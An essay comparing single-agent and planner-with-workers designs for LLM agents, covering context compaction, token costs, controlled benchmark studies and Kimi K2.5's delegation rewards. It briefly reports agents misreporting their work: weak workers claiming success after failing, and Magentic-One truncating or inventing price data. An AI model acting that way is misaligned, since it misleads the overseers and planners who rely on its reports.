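A single agent on a long task has to keep its context from filling up, and one way to do this is to load less at the start. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with templates and scripts. The agent first sees only a short description of each skill and loads the rest when a task needs it. Tool search does the same for tools. Anthropic says it can cut token use by up to 85% and help the agent choose tools more accurately. Anthropic has also shortened Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for its more capable models, partly by moving material into skills and tools that load on demand.

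This removes one of the main reasons for having specialised workers, which was that one agent could not handle all the workers' instructions and tools at once. It doesn't help with the history, because any skill or file the agent reads stays in its context. The agent also has to recognise from a one-line description that it needs a skill. If the warning about cents is in a skill called "currency formats", an agent that sees no currency problem will not open that skill.

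To compact the agent's history, Cognition trained a separate model to pick out which details of earlier work to keep. Yan, quoted on jxnl.co, said that this took a lot of effort and was worthwhile because Cognition wants to take on ever harder engineering tasks. Yan also treats planning as a way to manage context. Devin reads the code and writes a plan before it changes anything, so it can refer to a stable plan instead of working out its goals again from each compressed history.

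An agent can also keep notes on disk. For the payment migration, a progress file might list the user's constraint, the services that have moved, the tests that passed, the decisions made and the reasons for them, and the next step. After each service, the agent updates the file and commits its code. When a new session begins with an empty context, the agent reads the file, looks at the recent commits, runs the tests, and picks up the next service. The notes also survive a session crash, which would erase a summary kept only in the context.

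*Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports similar advice from a talk by Clement Pang, who spent six months building a system for running many agents. Pang recommends giving agents a specification outside their context window that they can read, search and edit as they work. In his system, an agent that is running out of context can also hand over to a new agent instead of compacting. The two exchange information before the old one stops. The new agent can presumably ask about things that the old one would not have thought to write down, though it still has to think of the question.

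### Compaction as a handoff

All of these methods bring back the summary problem inside one agent. Let $m_k$ be the summary or progress file after $k$ compactions, and $h_t$ everything the agent has seen since. The agent then chooses by

$$u_t = \pi(g, m_k, h_t), \qquad m_{k+1} = S(m_k, h_t),$$

where the second formula applies at the moment of the next compaction. Magentic-One's planner is in the same position, with its ledger as $m_k$ and its current conversation as $h_t$. The later agent plans from what the earlier one wrote, and if the earlier one wrote "refunds done, all tests pass", the later one has no more reason to doubt it than a planner would.

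Suppose the agent compacts its history after every three services. By the time it reaches the tenth, what it learned from the first has been compacted three times. If a compaction is as reliable as a handoff, a detail from the first service is as likely to be lost as one passed through three handoffs in a layered system.

Unstated decisions can also conflict after compaction. If the summary omits the rounding rule, the agent may round to the nearest cent in the first three services and down in the next three. The risk is smaller than with parallel workers because the first three services are finished when the agent starts on the fourth, so it can open their code and copy what it did. The agent has also seen the user's request and the reasons for each choice when it writes the summary, whereas a worker often has only its own instructions. Between compactions, the agent still has the complete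 recent history.

Yan's strongest argument against dividing the work is the one about conflicting decisions. The argument about lost context applies fully only while the whole history fits in one context window. Beyond that point, a single agent loses details when it compacts its history, while divided agents lose them at handoffs. Belcak and colleagues found that frontier models handle compaction well on many tasks. This helps the single agent, but models that summarize well should also write better handoff reports.

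### The case for isolated contexts

People who favour workers say that leaving things out is an advantage. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* says that a long session accumulates "every file read, every tangent explored, every half-finished thought". A worker can instead read dozens of files to find out how an existing service checks passwords, and return one paragraph.

Handing a subtask to a worker works best, according to Anthropic, when the subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them are irrelevant to the main task, and there are clear criteria for what the worker should extract. The last condition is the hardest to meet. For example, if the main agent asks which functions of the old payment library a service uses, it will get a correct list but won't learn that the new library represents amounts in cents, because it didn't know to ask about units. An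 agent that had read the files itself might have noticed the units.

Isolation also uses more tokens, 3 to 10 times as many by Anthropic's estimate. Each agent needs its own copy of the relevant context, and agents use further tokens to exchange messages and summarize results. *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes older Anthropic figures, in which agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. By those figures, multi-agent systems use nearly four times as many tokens as single agents, which is roughly consistent with the newer estimate, although the figures are averages over different tasks.

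The estimate is surprising, because on very long work the arithmetic favours workers. A single agent sends its whole history to the model in every round. If each of $N$ rounds adds $a$ tokens, the model reads about

$$\frac{aN^2}{2}$$

tokens in total. Dividing the rounds equally among $k$ workers with separate contexts divides this by $k$. For 600 rounds of 1,000 tokens, one agent's model reads about 180 million tokens, and 12 workers' models read 15 million between them. But the calculation leaves out the planner and assumes that workers never read the same file twice or redo each other's work. Caching also makes rereading much cheaper, since the model can reuse its earlier processing of text that hasn't changed, and Yan says that Cognition built its system around this. Compaction shortens the history as well. Anthropic's estimate therefore probably holds for typical tasks, but a developer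 shouldn't assume that it holds for a migration that runs for days.

### When each side recommends the other design

Anthropic and Cognition now agree on more than their articles' titles suggest. In the October article, Anthropic recommends workers when a single agent gets measurably worse as its context grows, when several tasks have to run in parallel in disposable contexts, or when one agent struggles to choose the right tools or has conflicting instructions. For Claude Code, its rule of thumb is to delegate when a task requires exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent pieces. It prefers a single context when each step needs the previous step's full output, when two agents would edit the same file, or when the job is small.

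Cognition recommends adding agents to review or advise, and using a manager agent with child agents when the work is too large for one agent. Both companies favor reviewers that have not seen the history. Pang does too, because these reviewers regularly spot an option the original agent never considered.

Neither set of rules gives a way to tell in advance whether pieces are independent. Twelve payment services share a currency format, a rounding rule and a constraint on their interfaces, even though they look independent and easily exceed Anthropic's threshold of three. One reasonable compromise would be to have a single agent move the invoices service first and write down every decision it made and why. Workers would then get the other services along with those notes. This would probably have prevented the conflicts over cents and rounding, but it would not have revealed the problem with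 partial refunds, because the invoices service doesn't issue any.

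## Does separating planning from execution improve results?

The advice from Anthropic and Cognition rests mostly on deployments that outsiders cannot examine. Little of the evidence so far comes from controlled experiments that give every design the same model, tools and budget, and change only who plans and who does the work. The Magentic-One experiment removed several features of the planner at once, and Cursor never graded a lone agent on its SQLite task.

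In Anthropic's research system from June 2025, a planner with workers scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on the company's internal research benchmark but used about 15 times as many tokens, according to *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026). By the older Anthropic figures quoted earlier, the 15 is relative to a chat, and the ratio to a single agent is closer to four. Either way, the token budgets were very different, so the gain may have come from the planner or simply from more searching. The model is also several generations old, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

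### Five designs on six benchmarks

The largest controlled comparison first appeared in December 2025. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarises an early version with 180 configurations, each combining one model, one design and one benchmark. The latest version of the study has 260. Its models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest. The researchers gave every design the same tools and tried to keep the amount of reasoning equal.

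The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the central design, a planner directed three workers for up to five rounds and combined their results. In the peer design, three agents debated for three rounds without a planner. In the hybrid design, a planner directed the workers, but they could also talk to each other. In the independent design, three agents worked without contact, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them.

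These designs only loosely match the four arrangements described earlier. The peers debated, whereas DeLM's agents claim subtasks from a shared store, and no design had layers of planners. The study is therefore most useful for comparing one planner with one agent.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Central planner | Peers | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
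| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34% | 28% | 32% | 35% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

A central planner raised the success rate on the financial questions from 34.9% to 63.1%, but lowered it on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 28.2%. Across all six benchmarks, the single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, the central planner 46.3% and the peers 47.7%. Without knowing the task, a developer would have no reason to expect a planner to help. The small differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench mean little because each model tried only 20 tasks from each benchmark.

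### Why parallel tasks gain and sequential ones lose

The traces suggest a reason. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall. The planner split this task into three subtasks. One worker researched the recipe, although looking it up takes a single step. A second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third worker did anything necessary, and the messages among them used tokens that could have gone into reasoning.

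On the financial questions, a single agent searched one source after another, starting with the news and then company filings, but did not cover enough of them. The planner assigned regulation and news to one worker, the filings to a second, and the effects on operations to a third. No worker needed another's results to begin, and the planner had three fuller reports to combine.

Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the contrast. Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) scored almost the same on the study's complexity scale, which runs from 0 to 1. However, the score partly reflects how badly teams did on each benchmark, so it isn't independent evidence, and the traces are more convincing.

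Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, expresses the cost of dividing a sequential task as

$$C = k\,c_{\text{step}} + h\,(c_{\text{comm}} + c_{\text{recon}}),$$

where $k$ is the number of steps, $h$ the number of handoffs, $c_{\text{comm}}$ the cost of a message and $c_{\text{recon}}$ the cost of working out what the message left out. In Banu's example, a bug fix has three steps of 100 tokens each. One agent needs 300 tokens. Three agents need two handoffs at 45 tokens each, or 390 tokens in total, and they save no time because each has to wait for the one before. If three eight-minute reviews can run in parallel, though, with two minutes to assign and combine them, the work takes 10 minutes instead of 24.

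The payment migration contains both kinds of work. The 12 services can mostly be moved in parallel, but editing one service, running its tests and fixing what fails has to happen in order. This supports Anthropic's advice to divide a project by the context each agent needs, which would give all three steps to the same worker.

One result from the scaling study counts against the worry that planners lose context. The rate at which agents failed to use a fact the system had already established was between 15.8% and 25.2% at baseline and 8.3% with a central planner. The researchers credit the lower rate to the planner combining the workers' findings. But the tasks were short, with few handoffs and little history to keep track of.

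### How equal the budgets were

According to the study, every design used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but other figures in it are hard to reconcile with an equal budget. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the central design 27.7. The central design also had almost the same success rate as the single agent but 3.1 times fewer successes per token, which means it used about three times as many tokens. The researchers may therefore have matched only part of what each system used.

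The turn limits were unequal too. A single agent could take at most 10 turns, while three workers, each taking up to three turns per round for five rounds, could take 45 in total. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a follow-up that stops each system at a fixed number of tokens, describes the original protocol as looser than its own.

This makes the losses on PlanCraft stronger evidence against the planner, because it did worse with more resources, and it weakens the case for the planner on the financial questions. Even the independent agents, which had no planner, reached about 55% there, so roughly 20 of the planner's 28 points could have come from having three agents search instead of one. At most the other eight or so came from coordination, and the peers gained most of those without a planner.

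Single agents tend to do better when budgets are matched more strictly. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with multi-agent teams at equal numbers of reasoning tokens, on questions whose answers depend on a chain of several facts. With models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families, single agents consistently matched or outperformed the teams. The paper's theoretical explanation applies the inequality from the first section to messages between agents. With the same budget, a team has more places to lose information because its agents must pass messages to each other.

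*PACE* (2026) lists several other comparisons with the same outcome. In one, with 23 models and 5,500 runs, debate often did no better than having a model answer several times and taking the majority answer. These results are less relevant to planners because debating agents all work on the same question, while a planner's workers are supposed to do different things.

None of these experiments strains the context window much. A task that takes a single agent seven turns will rarely cause context rot. The long coding runs in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* are better evidence about context rot, and in those runs the teams led late, if at all, at equal cost.

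### The 45% threshold

The scaling study also found that once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, adding more agents helps little or makes results worse. This makes some sense, since a stronger agent leaves less room for improvement and coordination still takes just as much work.

Two of the six benchmarks don't fit the rule. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored well below the threshold, but adding a planner still made results worse. On Workbench, it scored well above the threshold, but the peers did slightly better. The researchers suggest that a planner has little to coordinate on Terminal-Bench because agents there have only two tools.

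The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker than the study implies. The threshold depends on whether the benefit of more agents shrinks as the single agent improves. The term that measures this is no longer significant once the analysis allows for results on the same benchmark being related ($p = 0.105$). The study calls the threshold its best-supported finding because a single agent's score remained a significant predictor under its strictest test, but that result only shows that the other designs usually do well where a single agent does.

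Chance can produce the same pattern. With 20 tasks, if a single agent scores high partly by luck, the next design tested is likely to score lower. On SWE-bench Verified, adding a planner raised GPT-5 nano's score from 5% to 35% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 70% to 50%. Both changes fit the threshold, but some of each would be expected from chance.

Kim and Liu write that a formula based on these results correctly predicts the best design for 87% of unseen tasks, but in the full study that figure applies to unseen combinations of model and design on benchmarks already used to fit the formula. When the researchers tried the formula on three newer models doing web research, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid would be the best design. A central planner beat the single agent with all three models, by 48% to 45% with GPT-5.2, 44% to 36% with Gemini 3 Pro and 48% to 34% with Gemini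 3 Flash. So the formula is a poor substitute for testing both designs on the task at hand.

### What the error amplification factors measure

People often cite the scaling study for the claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a central planner reduces this to 4.4. The natural reading is that these figures compare failure rates. If $E$ is the share of tasks a system fails, the task-level error amplification factor is

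$$A = \frac{E_{\text{multi-agent}}}{E_{\text{single-agent}}}.$$

If a single agent fails 40 tasks out of 100 and a team fails 50, then $A = 0.50/0.40 = 1.25$, so the team fails 25% more often. A value below 1 would mean the team fails less often.

Neither 17.2 nor 4.4 can be the ratio of a team's failure rate to the single agent's. The single agent in the study failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only $1/0.534$, or 1.87. A ratio of 17.2 would require the single agent to fail less than 6% of the time.

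The latest version of the study separates trace-level factors from task-level ones. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which use the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The researchers put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. Based on the study's average success rates, independent agents failed about 1.18 times as often as a single agent, not 17 times, and agents with a central planner failed about 1.01 times as often. Banu treats the larger figures as ratios of failure rates, but warns that they don't fit directly into a formula.

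The trace-level factor is a weak basis for choosing a design because it did not significantly predict success after controlling for other measures of coordination. It may still be informative about wasted effort.

### How a planner limits errors

A simple bound from Banu shows why a team with a planner should fail less often than one without. Suppose $n$ workers each do one subtask and each makes an error with probability $p$. If a single uncaught error spoils the result and the errors are independent, the team fails with probability

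$$1-(1-p)^n \le np.$$

Now let a planner catch a share $d$ of the errors before it combines the results. An error gets through with probability $p(1-d)$, and the team fails with probability

$$1-\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n \le np(1-d).$$

The payment example has 12 services. If the worker on each has a 5% chance of breaking a public interface, the probability that at least one interface breaks is 46%, with an upper bound of 60%. A planner that catches four out of five of these errors lowers the probability to 11.4% and the bound to 12%.

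The exact formulas assume that failures are independent, but the upper bounds do not. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, even if the failures are related. A shared mistake changes how the failures are distributed. If all the workers run on the same model and assume that the new library counts in dollars, either all of them will be right or all will be wrong. The chance of any failure falls towards 5%, but when there is a failure, all 12 services are wrong.

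A shared mistake also reduces $d$. A planner that checks its workers' reports for contradictions will find none, because the reports agree. A worker that uses another's faulty converter no longer has a 5% error rate, so the bound holds only if $p$ includes errors that workers inherit from each other.

The bound compares a team that does $n$ subtasks with an agent that does one, so it isn't an argument against dividing the work. A single agent that moves all 12 services, with a 5% chance of error on each, also fails 46% of the time. The bound therefore helps to explain why the central design beat the independent one on five of the six benchmarks, but not why either should do worse than a single agent. For a team to do worse, dividing the work has to raise $p$. This could happen if a worker lacks something it needs, but dividing the work could also lower $p$, because each worker has less to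 keep track of.

### Dividing the same task more finely

Santos measured this trade-off on value-added tax (VAT) decisions for 40 invented cross-border sales. For each sale, the system had to classify the goods, decide which country's rules applied, look up the tax rate, check for exemptions and decide whether the buyer rather than the seller had to account for the tax. The planner was ordinary software that followed a fixed order, checked each record and sent failed subtasks back, so the quality of planning could not vary. The model, tools, subtasks and checks also stayed the same, and only the number of workers changed. Santos compared these setups with a single agent that had no planner.

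| Design | Correct | Tokens per case | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no planner | 75.5% | 11,899 | 11.8 s |
| Planner, one worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 12.1 s |
| Planner, two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 | 15.8 s |
| Planner, three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 | 16.7 s |
| Planner, five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 | 18.4 s |

Two or three workers did best, apparently because splitting the task reduced errors in choosing the country but increased errors in the final decision. When one agent or worker did everything, the first error in many cases was the choice of country. This was never the first error with two workers, one of which only classified the goods and chose the country. With five workers, 39 of the 46 errors first appeared in the final decision, where the last worker had to reconcile four records it had not produced.

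Santos then gave the single agent a longer prompt with worked examples, so that it used nearly as many tokens as the two-worker design. It reached 76.5%, 6.5 points behind the two-worker design. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 16.5 points behind to 2.5 ahead. With only 40 cases, the experiment can't rule out that the two designs are equally good, and none of its main comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Santos estimates that it would take about 90 cases to tell whether the designs differ.

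A second part of the experiment is relevant to $d$, the share of errors a planner catches. Santos replaced one record in each case with a wrong one that had the correct format and cited a plausible rule. The planner's checks barely helped. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with one worker, 48.5 with two or three, and 46 with five. The systems later replaced the planted record in about 78% of cases, but the new record could also be wrong, and other workers might already have used the old one. The single agent's accuracy fell by only 19.5 points, but that comparison is unfair because Santos planted the error after the agent had finished its other decisions.

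When Santos made the single worker's first attempt time out, the planner started it again, and accuracy rose from 72% to 88%, the highest in the experiment. This used 2.9 times as many tokens, roughly the equivalent of two more complete attempts. Santos had not planned to test this, and the result needs repeating. If it holds up, letting one worker try again under automatic checks may help more than dividing its work.

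### Separating the roles without dividing the work

A system can also separate planning from execution without several workers. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared three designs on MCPBench, a benchmark of tasks that require tools. In the monolithic design, one GPT-4o agent planned, acted and kept its own memory. In the partly split design, a planner and an executor shared a memory. The fully split design gave planning, execution and memory to separate components and consulted the memory only on demand. Sompalle kept the prompts, tools and tasks the same throughout and varied the number of distractors (irrelevant extras) from 6 to 25.

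All three designs completed every task, so the comparison depends on how well they did it. With few distractors, the monolithic agent scored higher than the fully split design on all five quality measures, each scored from 0 to 10. Its lead was clear in choosing the right tool inputs (8.08 to 7.12) but small in planning (4.77 to 4.63). Sompalle thinks the monolithic agent did better because the raw record of earlier actions helps GPT-4o reason about the next one. The planner in a split system doesn't have that record.

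The partly split design did not come first on any of the five measures, and Sompalle advises against it. It had the overhead of two agents, but their shared memory did little to shield the planner from the clutter of execution. This is limited evidence against giving a planner everything its workers write, since each combination of design and number of distractors was tested on only 15 tasks.

Sompalle concludes that full separation is better when there are many distractors, because its running time grew by a factor of 1.38 as distractors were added, compared with 3.24 for the monolithic agent. But the monolithic agent was faster both with the fewest distractors (71 seconds against 189) and with 25 (231 seconds against 260). If both times kept rising linearly, the split design would become faster at about 31 distractors, which is beyond the range of the experiment.

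Tokal, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *AgentX*, found a larger gap in reliability. They compared a single agent with Magentic-One and with AgentX, their own planner-based system, on the same small applications. The single agent never failed. On web searches AgentX succeeded in 80% of runs and Magentic-One in 75%, and on plotting share prices the rates were 66% and 42%. Tokal and colleagues attribute the gap partly to having to pass facts from one agent's context to another's. When Magentic-One wrote its plotting code, for instance, it cut the price data short or made some up. However, the single agent could also keep trying for up to 25 rounds, while AgentX could not recover from a failed step.

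## Does the planner or the worker need the stronger model?

A planner and its workers can run on different models, so a developer with a limited budget must choose which role gets the stronger one. Many choose the planner because its early decisions constrain all later work. If it decides to move all 12 payment services before any worker has tried a partial refund, even excellent workers will carry out a plan that cannot succeed. A cheaper model may be good enough for the workers, which used most of the tokens in Cursor's SQLite runs. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* takes this approach and runs its workers on GPT-4o mini because each gets a simple, well-defined subtask.

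The opposing view is that weak workers fail at sensible subtasks, and the retries use up whatever a good plan saves. Weak workers may also report success when they have failed, and the planner then builds on the mistake. Most experiments favour putting the stronger model in the planner, but several show that a worker can be too weak.

### A planner, a worker and a memory manager

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters!*, tested this question mainly on web tasks, such as finding a surge protector on Amazon that meets certain requirements. Their planner uses a screenshot to update the plan and specify the next step. The worker, which they call an actor, turns that step into a single action, such as a click. A memory manager retrieves notes on similar completed tasks, partly as text and partly as numerical codes that the planner's model can process directly.

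To update the plan, the planner receives these notes, the existing plan, recent screenshots and actions, and the current screen. Its instructions are to record what has been accomplished, adjust the remaining steps, keep the plan to three to five steps and avoid repeating failed actions. Its output must end with the single next step, or STOP if the task is finished. The published update template has no field for the user's request, although the first-plan and worker templates both do. Unless the system supplies the request another way, the planner may never add a requirement that was missing from the first plan.

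On four websites from the WebVoyager benchmark, a single agent running the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 12.3% of tasks. A planner and worker running the same model completed 40.6%, and adding the memory manager raised this to 44.7%. The gains were smaller with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 36.0% to 40.7% and then 43.6%. The gains with both models were much larger than in the scaling study, where a central planner left the average success rate almost unchanged. But Wu and colleagues' single agents were weak, and the full system calls a model three times per step.

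### How much each role gains from a larger model

Wu and colleagues then replaced one part at a time with models ranging from 3 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept the other parts fixed. They fitted the line

$$y = \alpha \log x + \beta,$$

where $x$ is the model's size in billions of parameters and $y$ is the success rate in per cent. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation that the line explains.

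| Part upgraded | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 16.0 | 12.7 | 0.82 |
| Worker | 12.0 | 13.0 | 0.76 |
| Memory manager | 5.6 | 12.7 | 0.89 |
| All three | 15.6 | 18.1 | 0.58 |

If the logarithm is to base 10, which the paper does not specify, a planner ten times larger adds 16 percentage points and a worker ten times larger adds 12. Wu and colleagues conclude that the planner is the main bottleneck, because upgrading it alone gives as steep a rise as upgrading all three parts. However, the worker's coefficient is three quarters of the planner's. The separate coefficients add up to 33.6, more than twice the coefficient for upgrading all three parts together, so the upgrades partly substitute for one another. The gap between 16 and 12 is weak evidence on its own, because the lines are based on only four models and the size of the largest is not public.

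This memory manager retrieves examples from earlier tasks, and the planner receives the current screen directly, so the manager's low coefficient doesn't mean that a weak model can safely summarise the workers' results.

### Training only the planner

Wu and colleagues also trained the planner with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the choices from high-scoring attempts more likely. The worker and memory manager stayed frozen, meaning that training did not change them. After each attempt, another model gave the whole run a score of 1, 3 or 5 for correctness, coherent reasoning and efficiency. It did this three times, and the most common score counted. Every planning step in run $i$ then received the same credit,

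$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the run's score and the mean and standard deviation cover the group of attempts it belongs to. If two of eight attempts score 5 and six score 1, each step in the successful runs gets a credit of about 1.7 and each step in the failed ones about −0.6. A sensible step therefore loses credit if the run fails because the worker clicked on the wrong link.

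The training used 320 tasks on four websites. The table gives average success rates on those sites and five further groups of web tasks.

| Model | One agent | One agent, trained | Separate roles | Separate roles, planner trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7.9% | 21.1% | 12.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.5% | 26.1% | 27.4% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.9% | 30.3% | 35.2% | 35.8% |

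With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the trained system came close to Claude 4 working alone (36.6%). With the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, training the planner added only 0.6 points. The training raised scores on three of the four sites it used but lowered them in four of the five other groups, so this planner seems to have learned more about those sites than about planning in general.

Wu and colleagues compared training only the planner with training only the worker and training both together. On the four training sites, the planner-only version averaged 48.5%, the worker-only version 40.1% and the joint version 40.9%. The joint version used one set of weights for both roles, so training two separate models together might do better. All runs were limited to 15 steps, far too few to show how a planner handles days of accumulated reports.

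### Weakening one role at a time

*PEAR* allows a more direct comparison, on 84 everyday tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. It reports results for every combination of a stronger and a weaker model from the same family. One column of the table uses GPT-5 mini as the stronger model and GPT-5 nano as the weaker one, and the other uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the stronger and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the weaker.

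| Planner | Worker | GPT-5 models | Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Stronger | 70.2% | 64.4% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 71.8% | 40.8% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 48.7% | 33.8% |
| Weaker | Weaker | 57.7% | 29.6% |

Weakening the planner did more harm than weakening the worker in both model families, and a stronger worker could not make up for a weaker planner. Weakening the worker did no harm with the GPT-5 models but lowered the score by nearly 24 points with the Gemini models, apparently because GPT-5 nano was good enough to carry out these subtasks and Gemini 2.0 Flash was not. A developer can therefore save money by using weaker workers only if they can still do their subtasks, and has to test for this.

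A more expensive planner doesn't always help either. Claude Opus 4.1 planning for Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.6%, while Sonnet 4 in both roles scored 84.9%.

*PEAR* also varied which agents could see a record of earlier steps in the same task. Across nine pairs of models, success was 11 to 34 percentage points higher when only the planner had this memory than when neither agent did. Giving it to the worker as well usually changed little, presumably because the planner's instructions already contained what the worker needed. In one of the exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and success rose from 57.5% with memory for the planner only to 67.6% when each agent had its own memory and 79.6% when they shared one.

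### Where execution is the bottleneck

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from Wu and colleagues. They gave agents 104 tasks on live websites and, to test execution separately from planning, supplied plans derived from experts' notes. Even with these plans, the agents' main weakness was turning a subgoal into the right actions on the page. GPT-5 nano's own plans were wordy but mostly complete, averaging 5.5 subgoals where the human plans had three and omitting only 4.2% of the human steps.

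The two studies divide planning and execution differently. Wu and colleagues' planner looks at the page after every action and chooses the next step, so the worker has little left to decide. Aghzal and colleagues' worker receives a subgoal, such as filtering by price, and has to decide which clicks to make. The stronger model unsurprisingly matters most in whichever role makes more of the decisions. In the payment migration, a worker may edit a whole service before it reports, so it makes many decisions that the planner never sees. The web results with single-click workers are therefore a poor reason to use a weak model for the migration workers.

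Larger teams also need a capable planner. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten planners the same pool of worker models and eight kinds of task. The planners could not use tools or answer the tasks themselves, and had to divide the work, choose workers and combine the results. Average scores ranged from 25.2 out of 100 with Qwen3-30B to 50.5 with GPT-5.4. The planners were weakest overall at combining results. *SwarmBench* did not vary the strength of the worker pool, so it can't show whether better workers would have helped as much.

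*SwarmResearch* (2026) paired a Claude Sonnet 4.6 planner with workers running the cheaper MiniMax-M2.5. Although the planner only chose which earlier solution the next worker should build on and wrote no instructions, MiniMax-M2.5 struggled with that task.

### Rewarding a planner for delegating

Developers usually tell a planner how to delegate in its prompt. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, instead trained Kimi K2.5 to decide when to create workers and what to give them. According to Kimi's announcement, the model can direct up to 100 workers through 1,500 coordinated steps without predefined roles. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the reward for a task $x$ and solution $y$ as

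$$r(x,y) = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures how well the system solved the task. If this were the only reward, the planner could learn to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. A planner that is still bad at delegating gets better results alone, so it never practises delegating. The first term, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, counters this by rewarding the planner for creating workers.

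That reward can cause another failure, spurious parallelism, in which the planner creates many workers without dividing the task usefully. In the payment example, it might tell 30 workers to look into the new library. The second term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, therefore rewards subtasks that workers complete. A planner could still earn this reward by assigning trivial subtasks, so Moonshot gradually reduces the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, leaving only the quality of the solution in the formula by the end of training.

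Training changes only the planner. The workers are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the planner treats their reports like web pages or tool output. Moonshot froze the workers because one can make a mistake on a task that succeeds or do excellent work on one that fails, so the final result is a poor measure of each worker's performance. Training started with small workers to save computing power and later used larger ones.

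Moonshot also limits the time a run may take, which it measures in critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Bigr).$$

At each stage $t$, this counts the planner's steps and those of the slowest worker. Suppose each of the 12 payment services takes a worker 20 steps and the planner needs one step to assign work. Moving the services one after another takes $12 \times 21 = 252$ critical steps, while moving them all at once takes 21. If the refunds service needs 60 steps, the total is 61, and extra workers on the other services cannot reduce it. To reduce it, the planner has to split the refunds work among several workers. A useless worker that finishes early adds nothing to this count, although it still uses tokens.

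On BrowseComp, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% with workers. But a single agent that discarded its history whenever its context filled up scored 74.9%, so most of the gain was possible without delegation. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from the web, workers raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. These comparisons measure the value of having workers, but they don't show how much training the planner to delegate contributed, because the Kimi K2.5 report gives no score for the planner before that training.

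### Will training replace prompts?

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted this kind of training about six months before the Kimi report. At the time, Anthropic's research system relied on a long prompt that specified the workers' roles and how many to create. Epoch AI compared such prompts to "let's think step by step", a phrase users added to their questions until training models to reason made it unnecessary. An agent that knows the task should also be better able to choose the number of workers than a developer who wrote the prompt months earlier. Epoch AI expected major laboratories to announce models trained to coordinate within a year or two, and rigid prompted systems to gradually disappear. It acknowledged that the extra tokens might deter some customers and that tasks that need a lot of shared context would gain less.

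The first part of the forecast has come true. Zhang (2026) calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained planner in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, and reports that its successor, K2.6, can direct up to 300 workers. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train Codex and Claude Code to coordinate. In the 84 works surveyed, Zhang found no method that explicitly trains a planner to decide when to stop.

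Developers still use prompts to coordinate agents, though. Cursor dealt with split-brain design in July 2026 by rewriting its planners' instructions, and Microsoft still ships Magentic-One's fixed questions. Gao and colleagues improved their planners without training them, by adding lessons from earlier runs to their context. In the same tests, Kimi K2.5 ran more workers at once than any other planner but came ninth out of ten on average score. Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 in a different system from the one used in the tests, so its skill at delegating may not transfer well. Epoch AI's two-year period runs until August 2027, but for now the evidence suggests that developers are using training and prompts together.

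### What a stronger planner can do with a summary

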